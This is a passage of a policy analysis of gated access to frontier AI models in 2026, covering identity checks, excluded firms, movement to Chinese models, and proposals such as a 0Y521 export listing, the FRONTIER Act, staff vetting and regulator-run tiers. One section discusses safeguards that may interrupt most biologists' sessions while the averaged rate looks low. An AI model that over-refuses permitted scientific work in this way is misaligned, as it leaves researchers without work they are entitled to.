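Defenders of identity checks reply that a provider can delete the images once it has the result, as Yoti does after Anthropic's age checks. A provider that wants to trace misuse later could keep the result and the person's name but delete the images. A thief would then have less to steal, but there would also be less evidence if the person later claimed that someone had used a forged document.

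Gating also affects the privacy of customers who never show an ID. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data from Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledges that this has "real costs for us with customers". For example, a law firm that has promised its clients immediate deletion may not be able to use the model for their work. Monitoring is one of the better-supported benefits of hosted models, but the retention requirement is hardest on customers with the most sensitive material.

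Some people cannot pass an identity check because they have no official identification. The World Bank has estimated their number at about 850 million. Many of them are children or lack reliable internet access, so the number who would use AI is much smaller. Most ordinary use of Claude or ChatGPT also still requires no ID, but lacking one would matter far more if providers or governments extended checks to everyone. Even people with identification may not have a kind that OpenAI and Anthropic accept.

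### Researchers and small firms

The first previews left many excluded companies with a security problem. On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which owns the payments app Paytm, were pressing for access. They wanted to find flaws in their own systems before somebody else did. JPMorganChase had been a partner since the launch. The Indian companies would benefit from any repairs to software that they and the partners both use, but nobody in the programme was likely to examine code that only Paytm runs.

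Early access can also be a commercial advantage. Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could buy Fable 5, and the security companies among them could use that time to learn the model's strengths. The Toronto firm might lose a bank's business to one of these companies even if it had better testers. But no published study appears to compare the sales or growth of admitted and excluded firms, so the size of this advantage is unknown. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was probably too short to give anyone much of a lead.

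For scientists, Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguards may be a bigger obstacle than the waiting. In *Fable 5’s Guardrails Stagnate Model Progress for Life Sciences CIOs*, Gartner analysts Dennis, Harwood and Smith (2026) told life science companies to expect widespread lockouts and to apply for trusted access. They published this three days after the launch, so it is a forecast rather than a measurement of lost work.

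Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions interrupted by safeguards is an average, which can hide a heavy burden on one profession. As an invented example, suppose biologists account for 2% of sessions, and the safeguards interrupt 80% of theirs and 1% of everybody else's. The average is then about 2.6%, within Anthropic's figure, even though the biologists can hardly use the model for their work. Anthropic could show whether this is happening by publishing the interruption rate for each field.

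Many researchers in countries without official access use unofficial resellers, which don't always supply the model they advertise. A paper can then report results for GPT-5 that came from another model. Scientists who had full access may rely on that paper, so a regional restriction can also harm people it was never meant to affect.

Small firms also spend more staff time per user on the checks. If an application took 40 hours (an invented figure), a company seeking access for 40 people would spend one hour per person, while a company with two testers would spend 20. Both providers' lower tiers reduce this burden by asking for less evidence, but they also unlock less.

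### Have customers moved to Chinese models?

Critics of gating often say that it pushes customers towards Chinese models. RANE, a risk analysis company, wrote that US limits on releases could help Chinese rivals win sales from US developers. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to use smaller Indian and Chinese open models, and asked why they should "pay money to people who don't even want to sell" to them.

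Chinese models' share of use rose from about 1% in November 2024 to about 15% in November 2025, according to figures Nikkei cited from the venture capital firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. The restrictions of 2026 came later, so they cannot have caused this rise. Chinese models were cheap and improving, which is probably enough to explain most of it.

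The earlier trend also makes later figures harder to interpret. The Chinese share had risen 14 percentage points in a year, or more than one point a month on average, so a one-point rise between early June and early July 2026 would have been no faster than before the order.

Chinese developers tried to take advantage of the shutdown. Within a day of the order, Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.2 and presented the ban as evidence that foreign customers could not rely on American models, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant* (2026). Moonshot released a coding model the same day. Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48% the following Monday and closed 33% higher. Investors evidently expected the company to do well, but they were reacting to the new model as well as the ban, and a higher share price does not show that any customer switched.

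No published usage data from after June 2026 appear to isolate the effect of the order. A good test would compare customers outside the United States with American ones. Both groups lost Fable 5, but foreign customers had more reason to fear that it would happen again. If the order caused lasting damage, they should have moved to Chinese models in greater numbers and stayed there after 1 July. This comparison would still miss companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers, because their requests don't go through OpenRouter.

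The critics' view has historical support. In the 1990s the United States used export controls to restrict strong encryption. According to the law firm Bristows, the software spread around the world anyway, and the controls hurt American companies without much benefit to security. But Bristows also notes that encryption programs were easy to copy and ran on ordinary computers, whereas a frontier model sits on its developer's servers and usually needs a data centre. Those differences protect American companies only while open-weight models remain clearly worse.

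A company that wants to avoid another shutdown gains most from a model it can run itself, wherever the model was made. A hosted Chinese service would replace the risk of an order from Washington with the risk of one from Beijing. Tandon told Business Standard that closed models still lead in ability, and advised companies to make their models interchangeable.

### Is the cost worth paying?

Defenders of gating can fairly say that some of these burdens come from crude restrictions. The June order removed a general-purpose model from everyone, including people who wanted help with a spreadsheet. A narrow restricted tier for exploit writing would have let those people, and the Toronto firm's office staff, keep working with the model, though the firm would still have had to do the paperwork.

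Subsidies such as OpenAI's $1 billion of Daybreak access can also shift some of the cost. But that offer does little to help an Indian payments company or a biologist, and credits don't compensate a firm for work it has already lost.

The main defense of gating is that a serious cyberattack costs far more than a delay. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, at about $10 billion. A gate that cost its honest users $100 million a year would be worth having if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. That reduction should be easy to achieve by gating a model with rare abilities, but hard to achieve through the June order if Anthropic is right that other models offered the same help.

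Nobody has measured either side of this calculation. Even a gate that passes the test can be unfair, because its benefits and harms fall on different people. A hospital that avoids an attack will probably never know it did, and it won't compensate the Toronto firm for a lost contract.

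## What rules could replace case-by-case decisions?

In 2026 US officials decided access to frontier models company by company, and sometimes customer by customer. The proposed alternatives include a published export classification, a federal law called the FRONTIER Act, graded vetting of foreign staff, access tiers run by regulators, and priority for allies. Most would help developers more than customers. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer written reasons, deadlines and eventually review by a judge, but none of the proposals sets out an appeal for a customer who can't get access.

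Two hypothetical cases help compare the possible rules. On 1 March 2027, researchers show that a particular prompt makes a publicly available hosted model write working exploits. The developer thinks it can block the prompt within two weeks, and weaker models can do some of the same work. Meanwhile, a British hospital group with four security staff, two of them foreign citizens, wants early access to a new model to look for flaws in its patient-records system.

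### A published export classification

The Commerce Department already has a holding category, 0Y521, for technologies that its export rules don't yet list. The name covers five entries, 0A521 to 0E521. Under *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* (CustomsMobile, 2026), Commerce can add an item if the Defense and State departments agree. The item must give the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or Commerce must have foreign policy reasons to control it. Each entry describes the item, by model number or in broader terms that need not name a company, and gives the date the listing expires unless the government renews it or moves the item to another category.

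A hypothetical 0Y521 entry for AI could cover any model that completes a specified simulated network attack in at least three of ten attempts. This is an option under existing rules, but nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for it.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the June order against Anthropic, sent as a letter, had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. A 0Y521 listing would have required two other departments to agree, and other developers could have read it.

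Once an item is on the list, exporters apply for licences. Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* explains that the Bureau decides case by case, by asking whether the export could strengthen a country's military enough to destabilise its region. The only standard exemption is for official use by the US government, though an entry can add others. The controls don't cover fundamental research.

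In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick what the criteria for granting a licence were, how long a decision would take, and whether the department would write a general rule after public comment. A 0Y521 entry would answer only some of these questions. It would supply a general rule and a licensing test, but the test concerns regional military balance and is poorly suited to judging a hospital.

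A listing also wouldn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could list a model and still have clear authority only over transfers of its weights. A listing wouldn't stop the department from sending another letter, either.

Published rules can be confusing too. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), companies were unsure whether a 2023 licence requirement still applied after the government moved it into the Diffusion Rule and then announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to issue guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied.

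Export controls could be justified if the safeguards on a model like Mythos failed, according to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law. But the article cites the chip controls as a warning, because the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed over three years of restrictions. The restrictions didn't necessarily cause the narrowing, but the narrowing is a good reason not to expect a new classification to hold Chinese developers back for long.

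### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. Most of the bill concerns safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, but its emergency powers matter most for access.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the types listed in the bill, such as help with a cyber, biological or chemical weapon that is not publicly available, or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

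The secretary would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would have to state the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would be sufficient. Lutnick published no such conditions in June.

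After that, several clocks start:

- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
- The secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
- The developer can also ask at any time for the secretary to lift the order, and must get an answer within 14 days.

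At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, where a judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison.

These orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But this limit depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and Commerce could argue this is a different reason. The clause would also do little about requests a developer accepts, such as the one to limit GPT-5.6, because only the developer could sue.

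The bill would leave most of the access system unchanged. It sets no criteria for trusted partners and gives customers no right to apply, get reasons or appeal. It would not prohibit nationality rules either, since an order can restrict "particular persons or categories of persons". Developers would normally have to publish a report when they release a model. For a confidential preview with a security purpose, they could delay publication as long as they sent the report to Commerce, so the hospital group might not learn that the preview existed.

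Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could vote on a larger package in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns who may use a model. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

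### Vetting foreign staff

The June order also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected. It also cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of 2023. A general ban would therefore have denied access to many of the people who build the models.

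Just Security proposes instead that employees be checked according to what they can access. The proposal adapts technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers already use to manage foreign employees' access to sensitive information.

| What the employee can do | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Legal status and government watchlists |
| Query unreleased models, or run weapons and cyber tests | Also a review of travel, contacts and financial ties in countries of concern |
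| Move model weights or disable safeguards | A much deeper review, similar to a security clearance and repeated continuously |

Laboratories would also log prompts to internal models and their outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was not in any file.

Some employees would still need an export licence, and each application covers one person. Consider a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 foreign employees, only 30 of whom need access to controlled information for their work. Requiring a licence for all of them would mean 1,000 applications, while the graded approach would require 30.

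Section 4(c) of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed a week before the order against Anthropic, gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting. The memorandum sets no standard for clearing an employee and gives employees and companies no enforceable rights.

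Graded vetting is much fairer than a nationality ban, but it is not neutral. The contacts review comes from US arms-export rules, which treat continuing contact with a listed country's nationals as a warning sign. A Chinese engineer who phones her parents every week could face trouble that a French colleague would not. US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens for some weapons information, so Just Security expects laboratories to keep them out of certain tests.

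Employees could also find it hard to contest a decision. California law lets people request copies of some background reports that outside firms prepare for their employers. Just Security argues that these requests can expose counterintelligence work, and suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. It also suggests that Congress override the state procedures for a few sensitive jobs. These changes would protect investigators' sources, but an engineer could lose access because of an error in information she cannot see.

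### Three tiers run by regulators

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators such as national AI safety institutes, not developers, should decide how widely each AI system is available.

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, including anonymous users | Yes |
| 2 | Research, development and business | Registration, identity checks and recorded use, stricter as capability rises | Sometimes |
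| 3 | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full logging | No |

A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field where people use it, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

For example, a model with Tier 2 capability would probably move to Tier 3 if it could act for long periods with authority over outside systems. Calling it an educational product would not move it back to Tier 2.

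The maximum rule is cautious and easy to understand, but Toh and Jain give few usable thresholds. They would separate Tier 2 from Tier 3 mainly by testing for dangerous capabilities, but they don't specify a score. Their model requires access to narrow as capability, autonomy or potential harm rises, but they don't say by how much, so two regulators could follow it and write very different rules. They also set no deadline for decisions and describe no way to appeal them.

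The proposal would also change the market far more than the June order did. Tier 3 is for vetted organisations, so the public might lose access to general-release frontier models such as Fable 5. A regulator could avoid this by rating Fable 5 with its safeguards on, but a jailbreak could then move it up a tier. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish powerful models anyway.

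### Accepting an ally's checks

Axios reported in June that the sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. The aim of an allied tier would be to prevent this. British officials could vet a British organisation once, and the United States would accept the result. No detailed plan for such a tier seems to be public. Trahan's call for Five Eyes priority does not cover how vetting would work.

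Export controls offer some precedents. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have presumed approval for exports of the most advanced closed models' weights to close allies and refusal for exports everywhere else, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The arms-export rules that Just Security describes let some foreign organisations rely on their own government's clearance of an employee. This is closer to mutual recognition because it depends on a check of the person, not just on the country.

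The main advantages are that a government knows its own hospitals and utilities better than Washington does, and that an organisation would not have to repeat the same checks for every developer. The main risk is that one careless government could give an unsafe user access to every developer's models. American officials might not accept even a close ally's approval, since they reportedly objected to a South Korean telecoms company getting access to Mythos. They would probably want to keep a veto over individual organisations, and using it often would bring back case-by-case decisions.

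| Proposal | Who decides | Threshold | Time limits | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0Y521 listing | Commerce, with Defense and State | Significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy | Listing ends on a published date unless renewed | None specific to the listing |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Developer only |
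| Graded staff vetting | Employer, with government advice, and Commerce for licences | Sensitivity of the job and foreign ties | None proposed | None proposed |
| Three tiers | Independent evaluation body | Highest of four ratings | None proposed | None proposed |
| Allied tier | Governments on both sides | Not defined | None proposed | None proposed |

### The jailbreak

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend the public model on 1 March without prior notice if he judged the risk imminent and catastrophic. If the developer asked for a hearing the same day, he would have to decide by 31 March. The provisional order would end by 7 April unless he replaced it with a final one. Asking him to lift the order would be quicker. If the developer finished its repair on 14 March and applied that day, it would have an answer by 28 March.

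It is less clear whether the jailbreak would meet the threshold. The developer could argue that weaker models give the same help, so the assistance is already "publicly available". But the bill separately excludes publicly accessible information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose AI model. Commerce could therefore argue that a model isn't exempt just because other models give the same help. The June dispute would have depended on the same question.

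The effect of a 0Y521 listing would depend on its wording. If the entry described the underlying model, foreign customers would have needed licences from the start (assuming that using a model counts as an export), and the jailbreak would not change that. If it described the model with its safeguards working, the jailbreak could suddenly make the model subject to export controls, and the developer would face the same problem as in June. Three departments would have to agree on a new entry, so the process is poorly suited to emergencies.

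Under Toh and Jain's proposal, the regulator would give the model the narrowest access its tier allows, or move it up a tier, until the developer supplied evidence of a repair. This is sensible in principle, but without a deadline for reviewing the evidence, a two-week repair could lead to a shutdown of several months.

Vetting staff in advance could help the developer repair the model faster, because foreign engineers who had already passed a check could keep working, but it would not determine whether the public keeps access. A tier for users in allied countries might let vetted British users stay connected while anonymous foreign users lost access. That is reasonable, since the jailbreak is most dangerous when nobody can identify the people using it, though an attacker could still steal a vetted user's account.

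### The hospital group

The hospital group does best under an allied tier. British officials could confirm that it is a real hospital operator, check its security and pass on the result. Its two foreign employees might need a separate check if the scheme covered individuals. The group would still need the developer to offer it a place, because recognising a British check wouldn't oblige the developer to sell.

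Toh and Jain would grant Tier 3 access according to need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. A hospital group would have a mixed chance under these criteria. Its need is obvious, but four people may not be able to run a dangerous model securely. A British regulator could approve the group and still have no power over an American developer that prefers other customers.

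Under a 0Y521 listing, the developer might have to apply for a licence on the group's behalf. The application should succeed, since a hospital searching its own software is unlikely to affect a region's military balance. But a developer with hundreds of applicants may prefer American ones, who need no licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the group would still fill in the developer's form, as it does now. The staff-vetting proposal doesn't cover customers.

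So different proposals suit the two cases. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed provisions for the jailbreak but none that would help the hospital. An allied tier could help the hospital, but it has no procedure for a jailbreak.

### Should the criteria be public?

Keeping a model's capabilities secret has a serious purpose. Publishing a finding that a model can break into a certain kind of network may tell attackers which model to jailbreak and what to ask it for, and could do so before anyone has repaired the networks.

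Without published criteria, though, developers can't plan and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar companies alike. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein still found the facts "murky". According to Reddie, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" when he restored some organisations' access, but other developers could not learn from this what safeguards they would need.

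Much of this conflict disappears if the government treats two kinds of information differently. It has good reason to hide test questions and working jailbreaks, but much less reason to hide which organisations qualify for early access, what evidence they need and how long a decision takes.

The FRONTIER Act would partly replace case-by-case decisions with rules. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions and a justification for them, and send every emergency order to Congress within three days. He would also have to apply any assessment methods he had published before making a final finding. But the emergency section doesn't require him to publish any, so he could keep more discretion by publishing none.

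### Suspend first, or hear the developer first?

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for acting quickly. If officials think that a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the conservative choice is to suspend access first and argue about the technical merits later, because they can reverse a shutdown but can't recall an exploit once an attacker has it. A month-long hearing before any action would be useless against a prompt that people can share in minutes.

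The case for appeal rights is that officials make mistakes, which usually hurt customers, and that emergency powers are easy to misuse when nobody reviews them. Officials who know they will soon have to defend their evidence also have a reason to check it before they act.

The FRONTIER Act favours speed more than its deadlines suggest. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If he let the provisional order expire, a judge might never examine it. Another 18-day shutdown, for example, could end before the hearing decision was due. The secretary couldn't then repeat the order without materially different facts, which limits abuse but doesn't compensate anyone harmed by the first one.

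Narrower orders would make the secretary's choice easier, because an order that proved unnecessary would have little effect on most customers. The bill would let him restrict particular uses or groups of users, so he could block exploit writing for unverified accounts and leave the rest of the model running. This works only if the developer can reliably tell restricted uses from permitted ones, and a jailbreak is evidence that it can't always do so.

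### Who should choose the customers?

Developers have good arguments for choosing their own customers. They know what the model can do, they can watch how people use it, and they can close an account within minutes. A public agency would probably be slower. A company also risks its reputation if a customer misuses its model.

Early access to a tool that finds flaws in hospital software affects people who never chose the developer. The developer can favor a bank that spends millions over a hospital group that needs a discount, and it doesn't have to explain why. Patients could be harmed if the hospital group finds a flaw too late, but they have no say in the developer's priorities.

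Giving the decision to a government doesn't automatically solve this. The White House officials who reviewed OpenAI's customer list in June published neither criteria nor reasons, so the hospital group could have challenged them no more easily than it could OpenAI. The group is also British, and American officials don't answer to its patients. A published standard, a deadline and independent review of refusals would help it. A law could require all three even if companies still made the first decision.
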